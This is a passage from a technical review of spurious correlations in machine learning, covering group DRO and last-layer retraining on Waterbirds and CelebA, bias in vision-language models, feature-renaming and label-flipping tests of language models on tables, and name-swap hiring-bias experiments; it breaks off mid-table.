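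The method did not work reliably at first. A large network can fit every training image perfectly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the loss is close to zero in every group and there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the network from fitting everything, either with a strong penalty on large parameters or by stopping after one pass through the data. These were the worst-group accuracies on test images:

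| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Both restrictions made ERM worse and group DRO better. A network that cannot fit every training image has to get some wrong. Under ERM, it gets the rare ones wrong because they hardly affect the average loss. Group DRO instead minimizes the loss on the worst group, so errors concentrated in a rare group are heavily penalized.

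Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, where C is a constant. For the 56 waterbirds on land, this term is about eight times as large as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

A simpler remedy is to sample all groups equally often. After tuning, this gave 88.0% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ERM. However, group DRO lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.0% to 93.5%. On sentence pairs in which negation words correlated with contradiction, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM, while group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

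Group DRO can work even when the groups are not exactly right. When Sagawa and colleagues defined the CelebA groups by lipstick instead of gender, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, it still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups. To choose these groups, however, someone first had to suspect a link with gender.

### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO changes how the entire network learns, but the grey-background results suggest that this may be unnecessary. Even the model trained on perfectly matched backgrounds had learned what the birds look like, since it recognised 94% of birds in its worst group against a grey background. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the problem was mainly in the last layer, which combines the features that the rest of the network extracts.

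Suppose that positive scores mean "waterbird" and that a network gives a duck in a forest +2 for the bird and −3 for the background. The sum is −1, so the network predicts "landbird". If the last layer multiplied the background score by 0.2, the sum would be 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, and the network would correctly predict "waterbird".

Their method finds such weights as follows:

1. Train the whole network by ERM, without group labels.
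2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. From held-out images with group labels, take all of the smallest group and equally many from each of the others.
4. Run these images through the frozen network and fit a new last layer to the resulting features by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten different random selections and average the weights.

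Kirichenko and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy on four datasets:

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, sentence pairs | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

These results matched the best available in 2022 and took a small fraction of the computation. However, the retrained model may still rely on the background. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, also tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group while leaving the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

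Both methods also benefit from the Waterbirds validation set, in which each kind of bird is split evenly between the backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a developer would normally set aside a random part of the training data, which would be as lopsided as the rest.

### Large pretrained models

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from millions or billions of captioned images collected from the web. They classify a new photograph by picking the written description that matches it most closely, such as "a photo of a landbird". This is called zero-shot classification, because the model needs no training images for the task. Nobody deliberately tied two features together in the training data, so any reliance on backgrounds comes from correlations already present in the web data.

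*SAGE* (2025) explains how this could happen. A caption may mention the landbird but not the forest behind it. If most images with such captions show land, the model may come to associate the word "landbird" with forests as well as birds.

The largest recent comparison covers 194 public models. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested them on ImageNet, on blond hair in CelebA, and on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures of city cars and country cars. Each UrbanCars picture has an urban or rural background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, so there are two misleading cues and eight groups. The researchers calculated how closely a model's size and the amount of its training data tracked its performance, with 1 meaning identical rankings and 0 no relation:

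| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at recognising objects in general, but size did not predict how well they handled two misleading cues. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones scored 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars on average, but the individual results included 12 gains and 13 losses, some of them very large. In one family, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% and then to 50.4% as the model grew. The results are better evidence that size does not help than that it hurts.

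Sarridis and colleagues recommend carefully filtered training data. Models trained on one filtered dataset of about two billion images averaged 78.7% accuracy in the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size, and they attribute the difference to filtering alone. This is doubtful, because models trained on DataComp-1B (filtered) and CommonPool-1B (unfiltered), which have the same source and scale, both averaged 62.0%. On CelebA, however, the filtered version led by 81.1% to 52.7%. Filtering may help against only some cues, or the models in the first comparison may have differed in more than their data.

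Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of reliance on backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which tests 18 variants of CLIP, points out that a model may be wrong because it confuses two similar classes, whatever the background. Altering the model's internal representation gives more direct evidence. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reports that removing background concepts from CLIP's representation of Waterbirds images improved zero-shot accuracy in the worst group by 22.6%. As with the retrained last layer, the representation already contained the information about the bird. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a method for making such representations insensitive to backgrounds. The method worked almost equally well whether 95% or all of the training birds had matching backgrounds.

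Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, consider datasets like Waterbirds too contrived for testing models that can answer questions about any picture. They started from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly in existing tests and looked for errors caused by a misleading cue. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model says it is raining. For each candidate cue, they generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without. They kept 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

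All 15 models the researchers tested did worse than random guessing on the original 124 questions. This overstates the models' weakness, because the researchers had chosen questions that a leading model got wrong. The generated pictures are a fairer test for models that played no part in the selection. On these, OpenAI's o3 answered 50.0% correctly, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 37.4% correctly, compared with 78.8%. Random guessing would give about 41%. These models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how newer ones would do.

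Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16% to 42%. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the generated pictures raised its accuracy even on kinds of cue that were missing from its training, from 35.2% to 78.4%. But its overall performance fell by 14%, which suggests that the same shortcuts often give the right answer.

### Why a model prefers one feature to another

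When two features predict the label almost equally well, a network tends to learn the easier one. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto et al., 2025) uses a task in which the easier feature is the one computed from a shorter string. Each example consists of a long and a short string of 0s and 1s. The label depends on whether the long string contains an odd number of 1s, and applying the same rule to the short string gives the correct label in 90% of training examples. A network can therefore soon get 90% of them right without using the long string.

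Whether a network learns the harder of two tied features depends on the training examples in which they disagree. A network learns from its errors, and once the easy feature has removed most of them, only these exceptions lead it to learn the harder one. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image, such as a car or a truck, in the bottom half. When the halves always agreed in training, the networks relied on the digit alone and got 0% right in the worst group. When the halves agreed in 95% or 99% of examples, the networks learned the harder feature well enough for a retrained last layer to use it.

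The salience of the features also matters. In another of Barsbey and colleagues' datasets, each image shows a bright digit and a dim one. The dim digit determines the correct label, and the bright one agrees with it in 97.5% of training examples. They found that networks relied more on the dim digit when trained with a high learning rate, which means that each error changed their parameters by a larger amount. They attribute this partly to examples where the digits disagree and the network is confidently wrong, which produces a large loss and therefore a strong correction.

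### Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy

One way to stop a model from relying on a cue it should ignore is to delete the cue from the data, but this sometimes lowers accuracy. The other features may be too poor to identify the target, as when a photograph is blurred and the background is the best clue left. The deletion may also damage useful features, as when blanking out an athlete to hide their gender removes the weights they are lifting.

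Khani and Liang proved in 2020 that accuracy can fall even when neither problem exists. A post for the Stanford AI Lab explains their result with a linear model, adapted here as an invented example about fruit. Apples, pears and plums cost 2 euros each. Every basket has a stock code equal to the number of apples, plus twice the number of pears, minus twice the number of plums. The code adds no information about the price, because the fruit alone determines it.

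The training data consist of a single basket with one apple, a price of 2 and a code of 1. Many linear models fit it. Assume that training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as researchers suspect ordinary training tends to do. Without the code, that model is

price = 2 × apples

with a sum of squares of 4. With the code, it is

price = 1 × apples + 1 × code

with a sum of only 2. The model uses the code because it can then fit the data with smaller weights. The two models disagree about fruit that neither has seen:

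| New basket | True price | Code | Prediction without the code | Prediction with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pear | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 plum | 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Deleting the code makes predictions worse for a shop that sells pears, because pears raise both the code and the price, as apples did in training. It makes predictions better for a shop that sells plums, which raise the price but lower the code. The training basket contains neither fruit, so a developer cannot use it to determine which of these shops a new shop will resemble.

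Khani and Liang also show that balanced data do not solve the problem. Even if the spurious feature and the target are statistically independent in training, deleting the feature can help in one new domain and hurt in another. If there are two spurious features, deleting one makes the model more sensitive to the other. They suggest collecting more varied training data, and show that unlabelled data can be used to keep the full model's predictions while removing its dependence on the feature.

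To test the idea on photographs, they trained a small network to predict whether a celebrity in CelebA was wearing lipstick. The network received the picture and a separate yes-or-no input for earrings. Deleting that input reduced overall accuracy from 82% to about 81%. Accuracy fell for people who wore both lipstick and earrings or neither, and rose for those who wore only one. The earrings were still visible in the pictures, however, so deleting the input did not remove the feature itself.

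### A strength score for each feature

In 2026, a researcher tried to predict which of two tied features a language model would learn. Every training text was either computer code with Spanish wording or English prose, so a classifier could separate them by language or by type of text. On a test of Spanish prose and English code, the classifier sorted the texts by language.

The researcher repeated this with 37 features, including sentence length, emotional tone, capital letters and lying, which gave 663 usable pairs. Each pair can be tied together in two ways (Spanish with code or Spanish with prose), making 1,326 contests. One language model wrote the passages, and another checked that they had the intended features.

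All the main contests used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, in two ways. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole model until it gives the right label. A probe leaves the model as it is and fits a simple linear classifier to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. The outcome of a contest is the average log-odds with which the classifier sides with feature A over feature B on the test passages. One number per feature predicts this outcome fairly well:

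outcome ≈ strength of A − strength of B

Chess ratings work similarly. If feature A has a strength of 8 and feature B has a strength of 3, the expected outcome is the difference, 5, or odds of about 150 to 1 in favour of A. To test the scores, the researcher left out each pair in turn, calculated the strengths from the others and predicted the missing result. The stronger feature won in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes.

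For probes, a short calculation explains most of this. Suppose Spanish shifts the average activations by a vector a and English by −a, while code shifts them by b and prose by −b. The training classes then lie at a + b and −a − b, so the probe measures how far a text lies in the direction a + b. For Spanish prose, which lies at a − b, the score is

(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

The probe therefore relies on the feature that shifts the activations further. Fine-tuning is less simple, and its ranking of the features agrees only moderately with the probes' ranking (a rank correlation of 0.63).

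Features that run through the whole text, such as its language, were among the strongest. Lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest, which makes it harder to train detectors for them. For example, a classifier trained on emotional lies and calm truths grouped a calm passage about ocean tides with the truths, although every sentence in it was false.

Most fine-tuned classifiers shifted towards the intended feature when the prompt stated it, for example by asking the model to classify texts by how many figures they contain. The instruction had little effect on the probes, even though it came before the passage and could have influenced how the model processed it. It apparently changed the model's answer more than its representation of the text. Stating the feature adds a task description without changing the data, unlike tests that change the names of the features.

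Exceptions in the training data also helped. When the researcher added one of the two missing combinations, labelled according to the weaker feature, the classifier handled the other correctly in 69% of cases. This usually failed when the features differed in strength by more than about 12.7. The number of scattered exceptions mattered more than their share of the data, so it may be more important that Waterbirds has 240 mismatched birds than that they make up 5% of the data.

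A single strength score for each feature does not fully predict which one a classifier will learn. A classifier trained to separate confident, happy texts from hesitant, sad ones learned mood, but one trained on confident, sad texts and hesitant, happy ones learned confidence. When two features were about equally strong, some 40% of fine-tuning runs learned neither and gave nearly every text the same label.

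The researcher rates the study's rigour slightly below that of an interim report from a research training programme. An automated research system did much of the work, following human instructions, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, worries most about how the passages were generated, and gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being correct. The ranking held up fairly well in several other language models, but those checks used the same passages and automated methods.

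### How far the results carry over to natural data

In all the experiments with tied features, the experimenters chose the correlation and removed it from the test data. Waterbirds shows how a network behaves when 95% of the waterbirds in its training data are pictured on water, but not how many real datasets contain such a correlation or how often a correlation that holds in one hospital or state reverses in another.

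When Yang and colleagues searched for natural cases, human reviewers attributed 194 of GPT-4o's 11,225 errors, or 1.7%, to a misleading cue. This is a rough estimate for one model. The true share could be much higher, because GPT-4o did the first round of screening and may have missed cues that had misled it. The test questions are also not a random sample of what people ask.

The experiments also understate how much accuracy a model often loses by ignoring a spurious feature. The bird in a Waterbirds image fully determines the label, so a model can ignore the background without losing any information it needs. Tables about people rarely contain a feature that fully determines the label, which may be why group DRO did not beat an ordinary neural network in Reddy and colleagues' comparison. However, they measured average accuracy, which can hide gains in the worst group.

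Sagawa and colleagues knew which groups to compare because they had pasted in the backgrounds themselves. With natural data, researchers first have to discover the group in which a model fails, as they have done with subgroups of patients in chest X-ray archives.

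## Tests that rename, shuffle or mask features and labels

In the experiments with tied features, researchers altered the training data to find out which feature a model had learned. They can also change only the feature names. This could show, for example, whether Zeng and colleagues' embeddings of census records improved predictions because of the meaning of names such as "occupation".

Such tests reveal little about a conventional model for tables, which receives only numbers. XGBoost may learn that high values in the third column go with unemployment, and it would make the same predictions if the column had another name. *ConTextTab* (Spinaci, Polewczyk and colleagues, 2025) explains that TabPFN and TabICL, two foundation models for tables, don't use column names either, and that both were trained on synthetic tables whose columns had no real meaning. The paper's own model, also called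 ConTextTab, turns each column's name into a list of numbers and adds it to the representation of every cell in that column, so the value 30 is represented differently under "age" than under "price".

A language model processes the whole table as text, including the column names. It has already learned associations with terms like age, price or public insurance from its training text before it sees any examples. Renaming a column changes which associations the model uses without changing the data.

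### Ways of changing the names

Suppose a labour office gives a language model the record of an unemployed 58-year-old with nine years of schooling, as one of several examples. Researchers could present it in these ways:

| Version | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Original | age: 58, years of schooling: 9, unemployed: yes |
| Masking | feature 1: 58, feature 2: 9, target: yes |
| Shuffling | years of schooling: 58, age: 9, unemployed: yes |
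| Cross-domain naming | soil moisture: 58, slope: 9, landslide: yes |
| Label flipping | age: 58, years of schooling: 9, unemployed: no |

These tests change every example in the same way, so a model could still learn the task from the examples in any version. Masking, shuffling and cross-domain naming leave the numbers and answers unchanged, so if they change the model's predictions, the model relies on the feature names. Label flipping makes the examples contradict the usual meanings of "yes" and "no", and the researchers observe whether the model follows the examples or the usual meanings.

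A model can rely on an unstable correlation without relying on names. Renaming the columns would not affect an XGBoost model trained on state A's insurance records, but its prediction would still be right for only 30% of publicly insured people in state B. Relabelling tests also don't show whether a feature is a cause. A model may reasonably use the word "cough" to detect an infection, although coughing doesn't cause infections. Hiding the name "sex" leaves the column in the data, so a model can still treat men and women differently. Whether that is acceptable depends on the law and on what the model is for. Tests that change a person's race or gender in the input raise separate problems.

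### How much correct names help

In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on 20 real datasets from nine fields, including structural engineering, chemistry and biomedicine. The models were the openly available DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B and the proprietary Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model used in-context learning, which means it read a few examples with known outcomes in its prompt and then predicted a number for new cases, without any change to its parameters.

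Ma and colleagues measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average outcome. It is negative for anything worse. With five examples, the names had these effects:

| What the model reads | Median R² compared with masked names |
|---|---|
| Correct names | +0.343 |
| Correct names, rescaled values | +0.234 |
| Shuffled names | +0.046 |
| Names from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

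The researchers rescaled the values by multiplying or dividing each column by an undisclosed factor between 5 and about 32, so a 58-year-old might appear as "age: 580". The models could then no longer use their knowledge of how large such numbers usually are, but they could still use their knowledge of how age relates to the target. About two thirds of the gain remained. When the names were on the wrong columns, most of the gain disappeared, even though the names still revealed what the dataset was about. The models therefore benefited mainly from knowing what each column represented.

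Correct names raised R² in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and dataset, and the feature names alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Naming the target as well added only 0.009 to R². Telling the models to treat the names as informative added 0.014, and also asking them to consider causes made almost no difference. Perhaps these five models were already using the names as well as they could. In the tied-feature experiments, by contrast, most fine-tuned classifiers shifted when the prompt named the intended feature.

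The models still needed examples, however. With names but no examples, their median R² was −0.335, which is worse than always guessing the average. With five examples it was about 0.35, compared with −0.08 for the three best conventional models, which included TabPFN and XGBoost. With 100 examples the two groups were almost level, at 0.865 and 0.846, and the gain from names had shrunk from 0.343 to 0.04.

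### When a familiar name has a new meaning

In ordinary data the names and the examples agree, so a good prediction could come from either. Ma and colleagues separated them with 25 tasks based on textbook formulas. One concerns how far a beam bends under a load, which depends much more on the beam's depth than on its width. In the simplest version of the formula,

deflection = constant / (width × depth³)

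Suppose a beam 100 mm wide and 100 mm deep bends by 16 mm, and one 200 mm wide and 200 mm deep bends by 1 mm. Because width and depth are equal in every example, the examples don't show which matters more. A model must then predict how far a beam 100 mm wide and 200 mm deep bends. The beam formula gives 2 mm. If the names "width" and "depth" were swapped, it would give 8 mm for the same pair of numbers.

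Ma and colleagues compared each prediction with the one for the same two numbers in reverse order:

score = log[prediction(100, 200) / prediction(200, 100)] / log[2 / 8]

A model scores 1 if it predicts 2 mm and 8 mm, which follows the usual meaning of the names, and −1 if it predicts 8 mm and 2 mm, which follows the exchanged meaning. It scores 0 if it predicts 4 mm both times, which favors neither meaning.

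With the correct names, the median scores for different types of formula ranged from 0.61 to 0.98. They were 0 with neutral descriptions and negative when the names were swapped. The numbers in the examples stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the names determined how the models used the two inputs.

The researchers then took 12 of the tasks and replaced some of the five examples with ones that contradicted the names. In the beam task, such an example would show a beam whose "width" had the effect of depth. These were the median scores:

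| | No contradicting examples | Five contradicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| With names | 0.89 | −0.24 |
| Without names | 0 | −0.86 |

Without names, five examples were enough for the models to adopt the new relation almost completely. With names, the models ended up between the two relations. Ma and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating, in which the names determine the starting odds and each example changes them. If k is the number of contradicting examples, the probability P of the usual relation is

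P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − kb))

The number a depends on the names, b is the effect of each example, and the expected score is 2P − 1. With names, the odds in favour of the usual relation fell from about 17 to 1 (a score of 0.89) to about 0.6 to 1 (a score of −0.24), so each of the five examples divided the odds by nearly 2. Without names, the odds started at 1 to 1 and each example divided them by about 1.7. The examples had similar effects in both cases, but the starting odds were much higher with names.

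This account fitted four of the five models well. The researchers estimated a and b from prompts with up to five contradicting examples out of 20, and could then predict the results for prompts with more fairly accurately. The influence of the names fell towards zero as the number of contradicting examples grew. The account fitted DeepSeek-V3.2 less well, and that model made little use of the names in these tasks.

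Ma and colleagues also calculated how much weight each model gave to the names, on a scale from 0 (the names had no effect) to 1 (the examples had no effect). In the five-example test, the weight ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash. When the examples could not distinguish the two relations, Gemini's typical error was 17% and DeepSeek's was 46%. A model that relies on names is thus a good choice only as long as the names keep their usual meaning.

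For example, suppose state B's labour office gives a language model a few local records that include public insurance. If the model associates that name only with people who have almost no income, it will probably overestimate how many of state B's insured workers are unemployed until it has enough local records. Masking the name would remove this wrong association, but masking every column name would also remove useful ones. A more precise name, such as "public insurance, open to low-paid workers", might work better than either. Ma and colleagues tested physical formulas with two inputs, not eligibility rules, so we don't know how many local records a model would need here.

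### Separating the benefit of right names from the harm of wrong ones

If a model does worse with shuffled names, the right names may have helped it, or the wrong names may have misled it. Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, distinguish the two with these definitions:

content sensitivity = performance with correct names − performance with altered names

predictive utility = performance with correct names − performance with a suitable reference

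The reference is a version without the knowledge in question, such as a table with masked names. Sheem and colleagues apply the same definitions to other kinds of knowledge about a table, including what its codes mean. Subtracting one definition from the other gives

content sensitivity = predictive utility + (reference − altered)

They used this equation to re-examine TabLLM, a language model that classifies table rows written as text. Performance here is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. These results are for TabLLM without any training on the dataset in question:

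| Dataset | Content sensitivity | Predictive utility | Reference minus altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-g | +0.066 | −0.003 | +0.069 |
| Bank | −0.032 | +0.089 | −0.121 |
| Average of nine datasets | +0.112 | +0.088 | +0.024 |

Comparing correct names only with shuffled ones can give a misleading picture of how much the names help. If TabLLM scored 0.700 on Credit-g with masked names, it would score 0.697 with the correct names and 0.631 with shuffled ones. The 0.066 gap between the last two would suggest that the correct names help, but it comes entirely from the harm done by wrong names. On Bank, if the masked score were 0.700, TabLLM would score 0.789 with the correct names and 0.821 with shuffled ones. The same comparison would suggest that the correct names do harm, although they are clearly better than no names. It is unclear why the wrong names were better still.

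The choice of altered version can determine the result. In one experiment, Sheem and colleagues transferred models between health surveys from the United States and South Korea and gave the models relations such as that blood pressure rises with age. The correct relations seemed to give a benefit of 0.183 when compared with reversed relations, but none (−0.001) when compared with random ones. The predictive utility stayed at −0.002 in both comparisons because neither the correct version nor the reference had changed.

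A suitable reference has to meet three criteria:

- **Removal:** it no longer contains the knowledge under test.
- **Preservation:** it keeps all other information and presents it in the same way.
- **Setup:** the model and the training procedure stay the same.

TabLLM compared a prompt containing the correct names with one that listed only the values. The values-only prompt also lacked the surrounding sentence structure, so it failed the second criterion. Ma and colleagues' main comparison has a similar weakness, because their masked prompts also list values without any labels. However, they ran a second comparison in which both prompts had the same layout and differed only in a block that described each column. Feature names still raised R² by 0.305, which is good evidence that the names themselves help.

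Even suitable references can give different results. Sheem and colleagues masked the names with labels such as "feature_001" and assigned these labels to the columns in 24 different ways. Averaged over the nine datasets, utility was positive for all 24 assignments, ranging from 0.088 to 0.124. But on Credit-g it ranged from −0.040 to +0.045, although the labels were supposed to be meaningless. Small benefits measured against a single masked version are therefore unreliable.

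Names also help less when the model can learn more from labelled examples. In TabLLM, their average benefit fell from 0.088 to 0.007 after training on 512 labelled examples. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern with different models and a different kind of task, so this is probably the best-supported result about names.

Knowing what a table's codes mean can help far more than that. The American and Korean surveys code some answers in opposite directions. For three questions, on diabetes, high blood pressure and smoking, models given the raw codes scored 0.450 on average in the other country, which is worse than chance. Adding the documented meaning of the codes raised the score by 0.384. Over ten questions, the gain was smaller but still clear, at 0.197.

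Sheem and colleagues also checked 25 published comparisons from nine studies, 18 of which included an explicit claim that some piece of knowledge improved prediction. Of those 18 comparisons, only one had a control that clearly met all three criteria, 11 had controls that failed at least one, and six were described in too little detail to judge. The knowledge may still have been useful in every case, since a poor control leaves the question open. The sample is small. The two judges also agreed poorly on the second criterion at first, so they replaced it with six specific checks and judged all 25 comparisons again.

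### Telling memory from reasoning

Correct names can also help a model in an unwelcome way. Many public datasets are on the web, so a language model may have seen the very rows on which researchers test it. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, call this contamination. To detect it, they hid some of the values in a row and asked the model to choose the right ones from five options. They did this with four versions of each table:

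- The real table.
- A table that draws each column's values at random, which keeps their frequencies but breaks up the rows.
- An obfuscated table, in which the columns are called f1, f2 and so on, and codes replace words such as "female".
- A swapped table, which keeps the column names but exchanges the values within each column. For example, every "male" becomes "female" and vice versa, and high numbers become low ones.

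The obfuscated and swapped tables keep the patterns connecting the columns, so a model that works out these patterns from examples should do about as well on these tables as on the real one. A model that recognises rows from memory should do worse, because the words or values it memorised are gone.

Silvestri and colleagues found signs of contamination in four of eight public datasets, including the Titanic passenger list and Adult, a widely used set of US census records. On the Titanic data, accuracy dropped substantially when they obfuscated or swapped the table. A stricter test, which asked models to reproduce whole rows of Adult, had found no signs of contamination.

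However, they count a model as contaminated if it beats random guessing on the real table, which is a lenient criterion. A model could do that without having seen the passenger list, by using the general fact that first-class tickets cost more than third-class ones. Obfuscation hides which column is the ticket class, so it would prevent a model from using general knowledge as well as memorized data. Some models also beat baselines that guessed from how common each value was, but those baselines did not use the relation between class and fare.

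Data published after a model's training ended provide a clearer test of memorization. Six of Ma and colleagues' 20 datasets appeared after all five language models had finished training. The models still did about as well as conventional ones on these six, so memory of the datasets cannot fully explain the models' results. Failing to detect contamination in an old dataset is weaker evidence. Silvestri and colleagues detected none in a well-known mushroom dataset that has been public for decades, but they warn that their method can miss it.

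### What happens when the labels are flipped

Researchers first flipped labels systematically to test whether language models learn from the examples in a prompt or merely recognise the task. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per class with flipped labels, such as positive reviews labelled "negative". They did not flip the answers used for scoring, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0%, and one that ignored them would keep its usual accuracy.

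Small models mostly ignored the flipped labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a large model at the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it usually followed the examples. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out written requests, weakened the ability to follow flipped labels. Google's PaLM fell to as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned version never fell below chance. The tuned version was better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so its difficulty with flipped labels came from the meaning of the words. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on tasks with arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow flipped ones, although the training included no flipped labels.

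Two studies from 2025 appear to reach opposite conclusions about whether small models can learn flipped labels from examples in the prompt. One of them, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot. Its main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But the study only counts a prediction as an override if it matches both the true label and the flipped label. With two classes, those labels always differ, so the rate would be zero for any model.

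His more useful figures come from an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly when given eight correctly labelled examples and 47.4% when the labels in the examples were flipped, so 52.6% of its answers followed the flip. The flipped examples influenced the model, but it did not fully adopt the new meaning. His prompts began by telling the model to classify the sentiment of the review, which supports the usual meaning of the labels and may have made the flip harder to follow.

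Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, found that all the models they tested, each with about 1 billion parameters, could learn flipped labels. They measured learning by how much more often a model gave the flipped answer with examples than without. By this measure, Krishna Kumar's Llama model also learned a great deal. Without examples, it classified 90.4% of reviews correctly and so gave the flipped answer for 9.6%. With eight examples, it gave the flipped answer for 52.6%, a gain of 43 points. The two studies therefore disagree more about what counts as learning a flip than about how small models behave.

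*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) offers an explanation for such halfway results. It examines three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on tasks such as telling animals from foods. Each prompt appears once with the natural labels and once with the labels exchanged. Let R be the pull of the examples and P the pull of the words' usual meaning, both measured in log-odds. The preference for the label that the examples support is then

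- R + P with natural labels
- R − P with flipped labels

R was between 2.7 and 2.9, and P was between 2.2 and 2.7. If R is 2.8 and P is 2.5, the preference with natural labels is R + P = 5.3, or odds of about 200 to 1. With flipped labels it is R − P = 0.3, or odds of about 1.3 to 1. The model has still learned a good deal from the examples (R), but the meaning of the flipped words (P) cancels nearly all of it.

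Small models sometimes follow the examples much too closely. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight examples that all had the same label. When that label was "cat", the models correctly classified at most 12% of descriptions of dogs. When the labels were a mixture of nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the models gave those words 42–67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. These results are compatible with the finding that small models resist flipped labels, because repeating a single label suggests that only one answer is possible, whereas flipping the labels keeps both answers and swaps their meanings. The models may quickly learn from the examples which answers are allowed, but have more trouble learning what each one now means.

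The problem persists in more recent models. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that in-context learning alone did very badly on a task in which "yes" and "no" were swapped, and that fine-tuning on the examples worked much better. Models that read images can also partly overcome their expectations. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), 16 examples greatly improved models' answers about pictures that contradicted what they had learned in training. Letting Qwen3-VL models reason before answering did not help.

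When a label's usual meaning conflicts with its meaning in the task, developers can often avoid the problem by choosing a neutral label. When Wei and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", the large models they tested lost little accuracy, but the small ones lost much more because they had relied on the words to recognise the task.

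## Tests that swap names, gender, dialect and other social attributes

An attribute swap tests whether a model would treat the same applicant or patient differently as a man than as a woman. The researcher changes a person's social attribute in the input, keeps the rest, and compares the two outputs. Masking the column name "sex" is a different test, which shows whether the model relies on the word.

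### From résumés to language models

Economists first used such swaps to study employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2004 study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with typically White names, such as Greg, received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, such as Jamal. A later study sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes how researchers then applied the same method to software that screens applicants.

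Gao and his co-authors repeated the experiment with 14 language models. They took 6,006 real job postings and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names. Each model had to say "yes" or "no" to inviting each applicant to a phone interview.

Only pairs in which the two applicants got different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. If names made no difference, about 698 of these 1,396 pairs would favor each applicant, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 40.

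The 13 later models gave a different picture:

| Model | Advantage for White names, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 |
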